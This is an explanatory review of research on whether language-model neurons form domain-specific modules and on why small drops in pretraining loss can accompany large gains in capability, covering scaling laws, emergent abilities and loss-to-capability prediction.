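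Some of the selectivity also depends on how few neurons the experiment disturbs. In the same model, raising the share of neurons disturbed from 0.1% to 5% increased the loss within domains from 18.3 to 43.0 points and the loss across domains from 2.0 to 16.6, so the ratio between them fell from 9.0 to 2.6. This suggests that the most important neurons for a task are fairly specialised, but the next most important are much more widely shared. Removing a domain completely would probably require disturbing many shared neurons too.

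### Shared words and formats

Tasks in the same domain also resemble each other on the surface. Physical tasks mention objects and materials, while social tasks mention people and feelings. The neurons could be responding to these topics without contributing to the reasoning.

Han and colleagues tested in two ways whether similarity between prompts could explain why tasks in the same domain shared neurons. First, they had an algorithm sort the tasks into four groups, using either neuron overlap or prompt similarity. They compared the groups with the four domains using the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for a random one. Neuron overlap scored 0.78. The best measure of prompt similarity scored 0.39, using a model trained to compare the meanings of sentences, and a simple comparison of vocabulary scored 0.12. Second, they controlled for each measure of prompt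 similarity and found that belonging to the same domain still predicted neuron overlap.

Second, they repeated the analysis on GPT-2 Small, which has 124 million weights. The model got 77% of the language pairs right but only 3% to 9% of the pairs in the reasoning domains. These scores are below the 25% expected from guessing because GPT-2 usually preferred the same answer to both prompts. Its neurons showed some grouping by domain, but most of this grouping disappeared when they left out the language tasks. If shared words were enough to produce the groups, GPT-2 should have shown them more clearly.

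GPT-2 is a weak control, though. Attribution patching is used to find neurons that shift a model's preference between two answers, and GPT-2's preference barely changed between the prompts, so its lists of top neurons for reasoning may be mostly noise. A much larger model could also recognise a topic more reliably than GPT-2 without using separate neurons to reason about it.

Neither control deals fully with the form of the answers. The similarity measures used only the prompts, while attribution patching was applied to neurons just before the model answered. Many of the arithmetic tasks have a number as the answer, so they could share neurons that prepare the model to write one. Seven of the nine physical tasks have the same layout, with two worked examples followed by a new case that needs a short label such as "floats" or "sinks". However, sums written in symbols share neurons with sums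 written in words, even though the answers look different.

Varying format and domain separately would help. Three of the social tasks also use two worked examples, so researchers could check whether these tasks share more neurons with the physical tasks that have this layout or with the other social tasks. They could also ask a model a grammatical question and a physical question about the same sentence.

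### Earlier work on language and reasoning

Neuroscientists find the brain's language areas with a localizer, which compares two conditions that differ in the function of interest, such as reading sentences and reading strings of non-words. AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues applied this method to language models in 2025. Their main result, according to *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (2025), was that ablating the units they found significantly impaired performance on language tasks. Han and colleagues describe the results as mixed when AlKhamissi and colleagues used the same method to look for reasoning units.

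*Evaluating Contrast Localizer* describes a larger test, on 16 models, of units chosen for mathematics and for reasoning about other people's minds. It compares ablating these units with ablating random units and with ablating the units least active during the task. The second comparison tests the assumption behind localizers, that the units active during a task are the ones needed to perform it. That assumption would be wrong if ablating the least active units did as much harm.

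Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2026) divided language tasks into "formal" tasks, which involve grammar, word forms and word meanings, and "functional" tasks, which involve reasoning and recalling facts. Han and colleagues report that the study found some separation between the two, but object that the functional category combines several abilities that depend on different brain networks. Together, these studies provide stronger evidence for a distinction between language and other abilities than for separate modules for each kind of reasoning.

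### Lesions that work on only one prompt

*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) shows that the effects of a lesion can be misleading without a transfer test. The researchers tried to give 11 models specific types of aphasia by ablating attention heads. In Broca's aphasia, speech is broken and ungrammatical, while in Wernicke's aphasia it is fluent but makes little sense. They trained a classifier on transcripts of people with and without aphasia telling the story of Cinderella or explaining how to make a peanut butter and jelly sandwich.

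For each model and prompt, they ranked heads by how much ablating each one alone made the answer resemble the target. They removed heads in that order until the classifier gave the target a probability above 50%, then restored any heads whose removal was unnecessary. This worked in 54 of 66 cases. In one case, removing 101 heads reduced a large Llama model's Cinderella story to a few fragments, although the model still answered that it knew the story.

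The lesions almost never produced the same type of aphasia on other prompts. Broca and Wernicke lesions produced the intended type in only 1 of 184 answers. But the lesions did cause general damage. Across all the successful lesions, the models correctly answered a median of 4 out of 15 short questions on comprehension and repetition, compared with 8.5 when intact. The damage also extended beyond language, as the probability of the correct answer on two sets of exam questions typically fell to about 41% of its original value.

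According to the abstract, the experiments isolated language functions in discrete circuits, but the transfer results are evidence against this. The search seems to have found combinations of heads that pushed one answer past the classifier's threshold. The Broca and Wernicke lesions also overlapped. For the same model and prompt, a median of 54% of the heads in the smaller lesion were also in the larger one, about three times as many as expected by chance.

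This doesn't directly contradict Han and colleagues, who studied feed-forward neurons rather than attention heads, found them using many examples of each task, and measured accuracy rather than the type of mistake. A search based on only one answer could also miss a real grammar module.

The same models did carry a type of aphasia over to new prompts when the researchers instead added a vector to the residual stream, calculated from the difference between the model's activations on transcripts from patients and from healthy speakers. The classifier found the intended type in 67 of 153 answers, compared with 1 of 139 for the lesions. So the difference between the two types may depend more on directions spread over many units than on particular heads, which fits the earlier results from ablating subspaces. But these directions were still very similar to each other, with a typical cosine similarity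 between 0.79 and 0.90.

### Neurons shared between languages

Le and Li (2026), in *CRANE*, looked for neurons specific to English, Chinese or Vietnamese in Llama 2 7B. They estimated how much each neuron contributed to the model's output on texts in each language. They then zeroed the neurons whose contributions were unusually concentrated in a few texts in one language but not in the others. These were the scores on a multiple-choice test in each language:

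| Neurons zeroed | English | Chinese | Vietnamese |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8% | 34.7% | 37.2% |
| English | 34.8% | 28.0% | 28.1% |
| Chinese | 43.7% | 33.1% | 33.4% |
| Vietnamese | 35.2% | 28.2% | 22.3% |
| Random, matched to the Chinese set | 43.8% | 31.7% | 36.0% |

Le and Li describe the neurons as "language-selective but non-exclusive". The Vietnamese set supports this best, since zeroing it lowered scores by 14.9 points in Vietnamese, 10.6 in English and 6.5 in Chinese. The Chinese set does not support it, because zeroing it lowered Chinese scores less than zeroing random neurons did.

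The English neurons look selective for English only when the drop in score is measured in percentage points. Each question has four options, so guessing would score about 25%. Zeroing these neurons removed 53% of the model's advantage over guessing in English, 69% in Chinese and 75% in Vietnamese. The neurons may be involved in processing that every language requires, with larger proportional losses in Chinese and Vietnamese because the model was weaker in them to begin with. The scores are close enough to guessing that the exact percentages are uncertain, but the results are poor evidence for a separate English module.

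### Looking for modules without choosing the domains first

Han and colleagues took their four domains from neuroscience, and they note that researchers haven't directly tested many of the tasks on people's brains. A different set of categories might fit the models as well or better. Researchers can avoid choosing categories in advance by grouping the parts of a model first and then finding out what each group does.

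Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025), in *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities*, pruned Llama 2 7B and two related models separately for each of 174 sets of multiple-choice questions and recorded which parts remained. They also had ChatGPT label the skills each question required. Skills that depended on similar parts of the model formed groups, but these groups didn't match standard categories such as memory or social cognition.

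Bhandari and colleagues then trained only the parts linked to the relevant skills. This gave no clear advantage over training random parts of the same total size, and training the whole model worked best. They conclude that skills are spread across the network and depend on how its parts interact.

The analysis treated whole weight matrices as modules, and each matrix serves thousands of neurons. If two domains used different neurons in the same layer, as they did in the larger models, this method would probably miss the separation. The training results are also only indirect evidence of which parts the model used before the extra training.

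In *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) grouped individual neurons in three Qwen2.5 models with up to 7 billion weights. Their algorithm sorts neurons and texts into paired groups, so that each group of neurons is especially active on its own texts, and it favours groups of similar size. The groups it found without labels included recognisable ones for programming, mathematics and writing.

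In the largest model, the average activity of 20 groups of neurons was enough to tell seven categories of text apart with 82% accuracy. But a standard clustering method reached 80%, so the result is little evidence that the new groups are the model's true parts. The algorithm puts every neuron in exactly one group, and Yu and colleagues choose the number of groups. When they asked for 20 groups instead of 10, programming and writing each split into narrower subjects. That could reflect modules inside modules, or a continuous range of specialisation that the algorithm divides into however many groups they request. They didn't ablate the groups, so their results show which neurons are active together but not which abilities depend on them.

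### Modules or gradual specialisation?

Each design deals with a different weakness in the evidence:

| Design | Objection it answers | Objection that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Choose neurons on one task and test them on others (Han and colleagues) | The selection itself guarantees selective damage | Tasks in a domain may share a format |
| Repeat the test with mean and zero ablation (Han and colleagues) | Misleading values cause all the damage | Other neurons may hide part of the loss |
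| Test a lesion on new prompts (*Language Impairment*) | The lesion only fits the answer used to find it | A poor search may miss a real module |
| Compare with random lesions of equal size (Le and Li) | Any lesion of that size would do the same harm | Some languages may be easier to damage |
| Group neurons without labels (Yu and colleagues) | Researchers chose the categories in advance | The algorithm always produces groups |

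None of these studies clearly distinguishes modules from gradual specialisation, in which similar tasks share more neurons but there are no boundaries between groups of tasks. The two can produce similar average overlaps. In an invented example, eight tasks are arranged in a row, where neighbours have a neuron overlap of 16% and the overlap halves with each further step. If the first four tasks are called one domain and the last four another, the average overlap is 11.3% within the domains and 3.5% between them, close to the 12.9% and 3.0% in the real models. Yet the fourth and fifth tasks, which are in different domains, overlap as much as any other neighbours.

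The best place to look for a boundary is therefore between the domains, but few of the 46 tasks fall there. Nine tasks test arithmetic, for example, but no physics problem requires a calculation. Leaving out such tasks would make even a gradual change look like distinct groups. The clusters match the four domains well, but this doesn't show whether the groups are distinct, because the researchers set the algorithm to find four.

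The evidence for a real boundary is strongest for language. The top language neurons overlap by only 1.0% with those of other domains, and disturbing them barely affects reasoning, although the language tasks also differ from most of the others in format. The evidence is weaker for physical and social reasoning, where overlap within each domain is less than three times the overlap with other domains. Gradual specialisation fits those results at least as well as separate modules do.

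## Why can a small change in loss go with a large change in capability?

According to the write-up of the 2023 pruning test, a small rise in loss could hide serious damage to a skill. Similarly, when developers train larger models, the loss falls slowly and steadily, while the models become able to do things that smaller ones could not.

### How slowly loss falls

A scaling law is an equation that relates a model's loss to the resources used to train it. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) found in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* that loss falls as a power of the number of weights, the amount of training text, or the compute (the number of arithmetic operations in training). Some of these trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude.

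GPT-3, which OpenAI described in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), has 175 billion weights and extended the trend by another two orders of magnitude. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) gives the fitted curve as

$$L(C) = 2.57 \times C^{-0.048},$$

where $L$ is the loss in nats per token and $C$ is the compute in petaflop-days, units of about $8.6 \times 10^{19}$ operations. Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, give the same exponent.

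Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by $10^{-0.048}$, or about 0.895, a drop of about 10%. Halving the loss would take about 1.9 million times the compute. GPT-3 used about 3,640 petaflop-days, which puts its loss at 1.73 nats. A model with a tenth of that compute would have a loss of 1.94 nats. Going from that model to GPT-3 would therefore raise the typical (geometric mean) probability of the correct token only from 14% to 18%.

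Nearly all the published fits that *Logarithmic-time Schedules* compares have an exponent close to 0.05 when the equation allows the loss to fall to zero. But the exponent may not be constant. In the paper's own experiments, a curve with two slopes fitted better than a curve with one, and the exponent for the larger models was only about 0.03.

The GPT-3 paper reports that lower loss brought consistent gains across a broad range of tasks, even though ten times the compute reduces loss by only 10%. A small change in loss can go with a large change in capability for several reasons, though how closely the two are related in practice is a separate question.

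### A skill may affect only a few tokens

Many tokens are easy to predict, such as the second half of a long word. Others are close to unpredictable, such as the name of a character who has just appeared in a story. Neither kind leaves much room for a new skill to improve the prediction. If a skill affects a fraction $f$ of the tokens and lowers the loss on them by $\Delta\ell$, the loss on the whole text falls by only

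$$\Delta L = f \times \Delta\ell.$$

Suppose one token in a thousand depends on a certain skill, and that learning it cuts the loss on those tokens from 3.0 to 0.5 nats. The typical probability of the correct token rises from 5% to 61%, so the skill goes from nearly absent to fairly reliable, but the overall loss falls by only 0.0025 nats. On the GPT-3 curve, about 3% more compute would lower the loss by the same amount.

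*The Scaling Hypothesis*, a 2020 essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen, gives an example with pronouns. In the sentence "Janelle ate some ice cream, because she likes sweet things like ice cream", a model that hasn't learned which pronoun goes with the name might give "he" and "she" equal probabilities. A model that has learned this would save one bit. The sentence has 73 characters, so the saving is about 0.014 bits per character, even though any reader would notice the wrong pronoun. In ordinary text, the saving per character would be smaller because many sentences contain no such choice.

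This also means the overall loss can't show which skill changed. A model that became slightly better at predicting where web pages put their line breaks could lower its loss by the same 0.0025 nats.

### Some tasks need many correct steps

A next-token score gives credit for each token separately, but many tasks give credit only if the whole answer is right. One wrong digit spoils a long multiplication, and one wrong symbol can stop a program from running.

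Suppose a task takes 20 one-token steps, and any mistake ruins the result. If the model gets each step right with probability $p$, and mistakes are independent, it succeeds with probability $p^{20}$. Raising $p$ from 0.95 to 0.99 raises the success rate from 36% to 82%.

The loss hardly changes. If $p$ is also the probability the model assigns to the correct token, the loss on these tokens falls by 0.041 nats, from $-\ln 0.95 = 0.051$ to $-\ln 0.99 = 0.010$. If such tokens make up 1% of the corpus, the aggregate loss falls by about 0.0004 nats. *Logarithmic-time Schedules* estimates that getting the learning rate (the size of each adjustment in training) wrong by 50% would raise the loss by about 0.003 nats, and calls that negligible. The fall in aggregate loss here is about seven times smaller, yet the model can go from failing most of the time to succeeding most of the time.

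The general relationship is

$$\text{success} = e^{-n\ell},$$

where $n$ is the number of steps and $\ell$ is the loss per step. Cutting the loss per step by 0.041 therefore multiplies the chance of success on 20 steps by $e^{0.82}$, or about 2.3. The same cut on a single-step task would multiply it by only 1.04.

It also matters where on the scale the improvement happens:

| Chance of getting a step right | Loss on those tokens (nats) | Success on all 20 steps |
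|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.693 | 0.0001% |
| 80% | 0.223 | 1.2% |
| 90% | 0.105 | 12% |
| 95% | 0.051 | 36% |
| 99% | 0.010 | 82% |
| 99.9% | 0.001 | 98% |

Raising the probability a model gives the correct token from 50% to 80% lowers the loss by 0.47 nats, but the model is still almost useless at the task. Most of the ability comes with the rise from 80% to 99%, which lowers the loss by less than half as much.

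Longer tasks show the gain even more clearly. A model that gets 95% of steps right makes its first mistake at step 20 on average, while one that gets 99% right makes it at step 100. The blogger Nostalgebraist (2021) describes a similar pattern in *larger language models may disappoint you*, after reading tens of thousands of samples of model writing. Larger models wrote sensibly for longer before making an absurd mistake, but their mistakes were just as absurd.

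This calculation simplifies real tasks. A model that always outputs its most likely token can get a step right every time while giving the correct token a probability of only 60%. A model that checks its work may recover from mistakes, which would make its success rate fall less steeply as the number of steps grows. Mistakes also tend to cluster, because some problems are harder than others. If all the mistakes fell on the same few problems, a small improvement per step would matter much less.

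### Much of the loss can't be removed

Even a perfect model would have a positive loss, because people could have continued most texts in more than one way. If $P$ is the true distribution of the next token and $Q$ is the model's prediction, then

$$L = H(P) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q).$$

*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) splits the loss into two terms, as do Henighan and colleagues. The first, the entropy $H(P)$, is the unpredictability of the text itself. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the reducible part of the loss. It measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones, and is zero only when they match exactly.

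When a text reports the result of a fair coin toss, a perfect model gives "heads" and "tails" 50% each and has a loss of 0.693 nats on that word. A model that gives them 40% each, and puts the other 20% on words that never occur there, has a loss of $-\ln 0.4 = 0.916$ nats. Eliminating this error entirely would lower the model's loss by only 0.223 nats, or 24%.

Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) fitted an equation of this kind while developing DeepMind's language model Chinchilla. *Logarithmic-time Schedules* gives their irreducible loss as 1.69 nats per token and the exponent for the reducible loss as about 0.154, so ten times the compute removes about 30% of the reducible loss. For a model with a total loss of 2.00, the reducible loss falls from 0.31 to about 0.22, but the total falls by less than 5%. An equation without an irreducible loss can describe the same data with an exponent of about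 0.05, so progress can look slow or fairly fast depending on the equation.

According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI used a power law with a floor to accurately predict GPT-4's final loss on OpenAI's internal code, from models trained with up to 10,000 times less compute. *Logarithmic-time Schedules* took the data points from the published graph and found that adding the floor raised the exponent from 0.067 to 0.120 and made the curve fit them almost perfectly.

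However, nobody can observe the floor directly, and small errors in it matter a lot. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) uses an irreducible loss of 1.9 in its fits. With that floor, a model at 2.00 would have only 0.10 nats left to remove, so an improvement of 0.05 would be half of what remained. With a floor of 1.69, it would be 16%. The two floors come from experiments with different training text, so they don't estimate the same quantity, and Kaplan and colleagues note that the constants in their own fits depend on the tokenizer. This is a good reason not to apply one paper's floor to another model.

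The lowest loss a model can reach also depends on how much of the text it can use. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) treats prediction from each context length separately, each with its own minimum loss. Many tokens that are hard to predict from the previous word alone are easy to predict from the whole page.

Image models provide some evidence that small improvements can be useful even when the loss is near its floor. Henighan and colleagues trained models to predict 32 by 32 pixel images piece by piece. By their fit, going from 100 million to a billion weights lowers the loss from about 2.36 to 2.32 nats per token, which is under 2% of the total but 26% of the reducible part, the part above the floor. When they trained such models further to name the object in a picture, the classification loss kept improving smoothly with model size, even where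 the image-prediction loss was levelling off. They suggest that a lot of meaning may lie in the "last few bits".

Reducible loss leaves out the randomness that no model could predict, but it still isn't a measure of capability, because it includes errors on rare surnames and page layouts as well as on arithmetic.

### Skills may be learned one at a time

Average loss can fall smoothly even when a network learns individual skills suddenly. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023), Michaud and colleagues propose that a network learns many separate skills, called quanta, each of which is either learned or not. In their model, the network learns the most frequently useful skills first, and the share of tokens for which the $k$-th skill matters follows a power law, $p_k \propto k^{-(\alpha+1)}$.

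Suppose the loss on a token is $b$ before the network learns the relevant skill and $a$ afterwards. Once it has learned the first $n$ skills, the average loss is

$$L_n = a + (b-a)\sum_{k>n} p_k.$$

The sum is the share of tokens that depend on a skill the network hasn't learned. For a power law, it shrinks roughly in proportion to $n^{-\alpha}$. If the number of skills a network can learn is proportional to its number of weights, the loss above $a$ falls smoothly as a power of model size, even though the network learns each skill suddenly.

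For example, suppose $\alpha = 1$, which is much steeper than in real language models but makes the numbers easy. The shares are then $0.608/k^2$. After the model learns 10 skills, 5.8% of tokens still need a skill it lacks, and after 100 skills, 0.6% do. If each skill lowers the loss on its own tokens by 2 nats, learning the 101st makes the correct token about seven times as likely where that skill is needed, but lowers the average loss by only 0.0001 nats.

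Michaud and colleagues tested this on an artificial problem made of many small puzzles, some much more common than others. Their networks learned each puzzle abruptly, while the average loss followed a power law. The evidence from language models is less clear, because as the models grew, the loss dropped sharply on some tokens but gradually on others. Gradual declines could mean that several skills help predict the same token, or that skills don't come in separate pieces.

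*A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (Arora and Goyal, 2023) assumes that each piece of text draws on a random combination of skills and that a model's reducible loss reflects how often it misunderstands such pieces. As the loss falls, errors become rarer across most skills together, so competence grows gradually. Halving the reducible loss should also let a model handle combinations of 2k skills as well as it previously handled combinations of k skills.

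In a simplified example, a model that fails at each skill 2% of the time gets a combination of five skills right about 90% of the time. If its failure rate on each skill falls to 1%, it does equally well on a combination of ten. Training text contains far too few examples of each large combination for the model to have learned them individually, so steady progress on the separate skills can look like a new ability.

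Nostalgebraist gives another reason to expect gradual progress. Raising the probability of a correct token from 1% to 2% lowers the loss by 0.69 nats, the same as raising it from 50% to 100%. Slightly improving a model's worst predictions can therefore lower the loss a lot. He expected models to become passable at almost everything before they became excellent at anything, improving in small steps, such as from seeming to understand something 10% of the time to 11%. But this argument is about what training favours, and it doesn't rule out skills that a network can't learn partially.

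Both pictures predict a smooth curve, so the curve can't show which is right. Researchers also don't agree on why the curve is a power law. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) describes the reason as unclear, while *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws* attributes the decline in loss to models becoming able to use longer stretches of context, an explanation that doesn't need a list of separate skills.

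If skills are separate quanta, pruning one might disable a rare ability completely while raising the average loss too little to notice. If competence is spread across many overlapping skills, the same small rise would more likely come from slight damage to many abilities.

### Are sudden jumps in ability real?

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. They collected tasks, including arithmetic and unscrambling words, on which models scored about as well as guessing until they reached a certain scale, then improved sharply. Extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted the improvement.

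Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argue in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the answers. More than 92% of the claimed examples in BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tests, used one of two scores. One requires an exact match with the right answer, and the other gives credit only if the model assigns the right option the highest probability. Under an exact match, the chance of success on a long answer stays near zero and then rises steeply, even if the accuracy per token improves smoothly, as in the table above.

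"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether apparent jumps in capability come from the choice of score, using arithmetic problems and models from the GPT-3 family. Improvement looked smooth when answers were scored by how many tokens were wrong instead of as simply right or wrong. Larger test sets also showed that small models that had seemed to score zero actually scored slightly higher. A model that gets 80% of steps right would solve about one 20-step problem in 87, so a test with 50 questions would often record no successes. A strict enough score also produced apparent jumps in image networks.

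A sharp rise in an exact-match score is therefore poor evidence of a sudden change inside the model. Sudden changes may still happen, since a smooth score is also an average over many tokens and problems, and the quantization model shows how an average can be smooth while its parts change suddenly. To find out whether they do, researchers would have to follow particular skills through training and across model sizes.

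The strict score may also be the one that matters. A program that is 95% correct is useless if it doesn't run, and someone assessing a dangerous ability needs to know when a model can complete the whole task. The sudden rise that Wei and colleagues described is real in this practical sense, even when steady progress on each step causes it. Their analysis also found that the loss on some of these tasks was improving while the scores were still near chance. The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest, because Wei and colleagues' paper is about whether people can predict a score from smaller models, while the other is about what produces the shape of the curve.

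Prompts make these curves harder to interpret, since a model may fail at a task it can do if it doesn't recognise what the task is. On LAMBADA, a test in which models predict the last word of a passage, GPT-3 scored 76% with no examples and 86%, with the same weights, when the prompt included several solved ones. The GPT-3 paper attributes the problem without examples to the model having no indication that the answer should be exactly one word. Adding examples lowered the smallest model's score by almost 20%. Part of an apparent jump in ability could therefore come from larger models being better at inferring the task from the prompt.

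Nostalgebraist found another case where a strict score misses some of what a model knows. Henighan and colleagues had reported that when they asked models of various sizes to name American presidents, the smaller ones answered George Washington for both the first president and the second. Nostalgebraist instead gave the GPT-2 models a list of presidents with their dates and looked at the predictions for each name. The small models often failed to rank the right president first but had him among their top ten. Because both the prompt and the score had changed, this doesn't show which one made the difference, but it suggests that the knowledge didn't appear all at once. In a later note, he added that preliminary results from BIG-Bench included two tasks with smooth improvement and two with sudden rises at around 100 billion weights.

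### Do the hardest skills come last?

In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Gwern argues that the last bits of loss a language model removes are the most valuable and require the most intelligence, because the skills involved each lower the average loss very little. The model starts by treating every byte as equally likely, which gives a loss of 8 bits per character. Learning how common each letter is brings this down to about 5 bits, and learning to spell brings it to 3 or 4. Sentences start to make sense at around 2 bits. By then the model has learned the easy patterns, and further progress requires skills such as keeping track of who is alive in a story or knowing that ice cream in a freezer won't melt.

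The claim that models learn common patterns early in training is convincing, because these patterns save the most bits and give the model the most practice. But what the model learns at the end may not be mostly reasoning. Rare facts, unusual spellings and the conventions of particular websites are also hard to learn and save few bits. An improvement of 0.01 bits might come from better logic, or from remembering thousands of minor place names.

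Nostalgebraist accepts that more compute will keep lowering the loss, and that a model that had learned every pattern in human writing would have a large share of human abilities. He questions how quickly those abilities would arrive. Most of the abilities people care about might lie in "the very last tiny sliver of loss" just above the entropy of text, a difference that could be so small that researchers would need much larger test sets to tell it from noise. In that case, the next tenfold increase in compute would bring almost none of those abilities, even though Gwern was right about what a perfect predictor could do.

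Gwern answers this sort of doubt by pointing to GPT-3, which could do much more than GPT-2. Gwern says that GPT-3 did so by halving the loss, but the comparison mixes units: about 3.3 bits per token for GPT-2, from a perplexity of about 10, and about 1.73 nats for GPT-3. GPT-2's loss in nats is 2.30, so the fall was about 25%, and the two figures may also come from different test text. The correction makes the capabilities gained per nat look larger than Gwern thought. It also shows how weak the basis was for extrapolating, as Gwern did in asking what another fall of about 30% would bring. Gwern didn't claim to know, and said that nobody had predicted which abilities GPT-3 would gain.

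Nostalgebraist disputed how much had changed. On most of the GPT-3 paper's tests, he noted, GPT-3 did about as well from a prompt as BERT-Large, a model 500 times smaller, did after extra training on the task. Some of the abilities that seemed to come from scale may therefore have been present in much smaller models, where prompts failed to bring them out. (He published the piece as an unfinished draft and no longer endorsed all of it. It also predates the much more capable models that followed, so his doubts about GPT-3 don't settle how far scaling could go.)

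He has the stronger case on the narrower point. The definition of loss does not determine how much capability improves when loss falls by a given amount. That relationship has to be measured, and one that holds for a particular family of models may not hold for another.

### People predict tokens worse than small models do

Comparing models with people makes this clear. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022), 60 people read passages from the web one token at a time, guessing each next token and then seeing the correct one. Across 18,530 guesses, they were right 29% of the time on average. GPT-3 was right 56% of the time, and GPT-Neo-125M, which has only 125 million weights, beat every participant.

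Practice didn't help much. Seven people who each made more than 500 guesses, which took about five hours, scored between 26% and 32%. Unfamiliarity with tokens, which often break words in odd places, may explain part of the gap. The gap shrank considerably when Shlegeris and colleagues counted only whole-word tokens.

Human loss is harder to measure, because nobody can write down a probability for each of 50,000 possible tokens. Shlegeris and colleagues instead showed 54 people a passage and two candidates, the real next token and one from GPT-2 Small. Participants chose one of 11 levels of confidence, from 1% to 99%. These answers show how likely a person thinks one token is relative to another. If there were only three alternatives, each half as likely as the correct token, the correct token would have a probability of $1/(1 + 3 \times 0.5)$, or 40%. The researchers estimated the sum over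 all alternatives from a sample of them.

People also did worse than GPT-2 Small by this estimate, though the exact size of the gap is uncertain. Sampling so few alternatives pushes the estimate of human loss down, while people's difficulty with giving accurate probabilities and having only 11 choices push it up. People also did worse in the accuracy experiment, which avoids these problems.

These small models were far below human ability at writing, let alone at science or running a business. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that writing sensibly requires finding only one good continuation, while predicting well requires assigning the right probability to every plausible one. A model predicts better if it has learned how often a website uses a certain phrase or which of two rare surnames is more common, but a person can write well without this information.

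The result also undermines the human benchmark in *The Scaling Hypothesis*. *The Scaling Hypothesis* assumes that people predict text at about 0.7 bits per character and that a model matching them would have to understand what they understand. Claims that people had a lower loss than GPT-3 also had weak support. One widely quoted figure gave humans a perplexity of 12, compared with 20.5 for GPT-3. Shlegeris and colleagues traced it to a curve based on ratings of how human various sentences sounded, which earlier researchers had extended far beyond their data.

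Loss can be a useful guide to capability among models with the same design and training text, because they tend to find the same things easy or hard. People and language models find different things hard, so a model with a lower loss than a person isn't necessarily more capable overall. Similarly, a large model after ablation may have the same loss as a smaller intact model but be much better at some tasks and much worse at others.

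## How well does pretraining loss predict capability in practice?

Developers usually train a language model in two stages. Pretraining teaches it to predict a large amount of general text, and fine-tuning trains it further on a smaller set of examples, such as instructions paired with good answers. The loss at the end of pretraining takes little compute to measure, so developers often use it to choose between designs. This makes sense only if models with the same loss have about the same abilities. That is mostly true of models that learned from the same text and have not been fine-tuned, but it is less reliable if either condition fails.

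### Models trained on the same text

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained three models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion weights on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens each. All three had the same tokenizer, nearly the same design, and the same mixture of English and Chinese text. Du and colleagues saved a copy of each model about every 43 billion tokens and gave the copies 12 tests covering factual questions, reading, common sense, exams and mathematics. When they plotted scores against loss, the points from all three models fell on the same curves. A smaller model did about as well as a larger one that had reached the same loss on fewer tokens. Another 28 models, with 300 million to 6 billion weights, largely followed the same curves.

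On eight of the tests, the correlation between loss and score was between −0.96 and −0.99. These correlations are weaker evidence than they appear, because loss and test scores both improve during training and would correlate strongly even if they were otherwise only loosely related. Models of different sizes also fall on the same curve of score against loss, which is better evidence that loss predicts capability.

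The correlations were weaker, at −0.83 to −0.90, on two sets of exam questions and two sets of mathematics problems. Scores on these four sets stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2 nats, then began to rise. The threshold also appeared on the exams when Du and colleagues measured the probability of the correct option instead of accuracy, so the strictness of accuracy as a measure doesn't fully explain it. (The previous section gives other reasons thresholds can arise.) The 2.2 figure depends on their text and tokenizer, so it doesn't apply to language models in general.

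Du and colleagues also warn that the loss on the training text differs from the loss on a task. Success on a question depends on the loss on its answer, while the pretraining loss is an average over documents, some of which have much higher losses than others. If the training text contains nothing like the question, the loss on the answer may also depend on other things, such as model size. The definition of loss therefore doesn't guarantee the shared curves, which are an experimental finding.

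Du and colleagues found one possible exception in the published graphs for LLaMA, a family of models from Meta. Early in training, the version with 65 billion weights scored worse than smaller versions at the same loss. They suspect that smoothing in the graphs caused this, but they couldn't check because they didn't have the copies of the model saved during training.

### From training loss to the loss on answers

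A way to study the connection in more detail is to split it into two steps, from the training loss to the loss on a task's correct answers, and from there to accuracy. Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*, studied the first step. They trained 528 models with 20 million to 1.7 billion weights, 88 on each of six collections of text. One collection was entirely code, and others contained little or none. For a given model, they found that the two losses follow

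$$L_{\text{task}} \approx K\,(L_{\text{train}} - E_{\text{train}})^{\kappa} + E_{\text{task}}.$$

Here $E_{\text{train}}$ is the estimated floor of the training loss, and $E_{\text{task}}$ is the loss that an ideal model of the training text would have on the answers. $K$ and $\kappa$ are constants fitted to the data.

The exponent $\kappa$ determines how much a further improvement in training loss helps with the task. If $\kappa$ is 1, the relationship is a straight line. If $K = 2$ and $\kappa = 0.5$, reducing the training loss from 1.0 to 0.5 nats above its floor reduces the loss on the answers by 0.59, or 1.2 nats for each nat of training loss. Reducing it from 0.5 to 0.25 reduces the loss on the answers by 0.41, or 1.7 for each nat, so later improvements help more. Brandfonbrener and colleagues often found exponents below 1 for multiple-choice tests, and suggest that such questions resemble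 rare parts of the training text that models learn late. The exponent from ordinary web text to code was above 1, so getting better at English helped less and less with code.

They also related the losses of pairs of models that had the same size and number of training tokens but learned from different text. To check such predictions, they trained one larger model on each text collection, with 3.3 billion weights and about 20 times the compute of the largest models used to fit the curves. The curves predicted the larger models' losses well.

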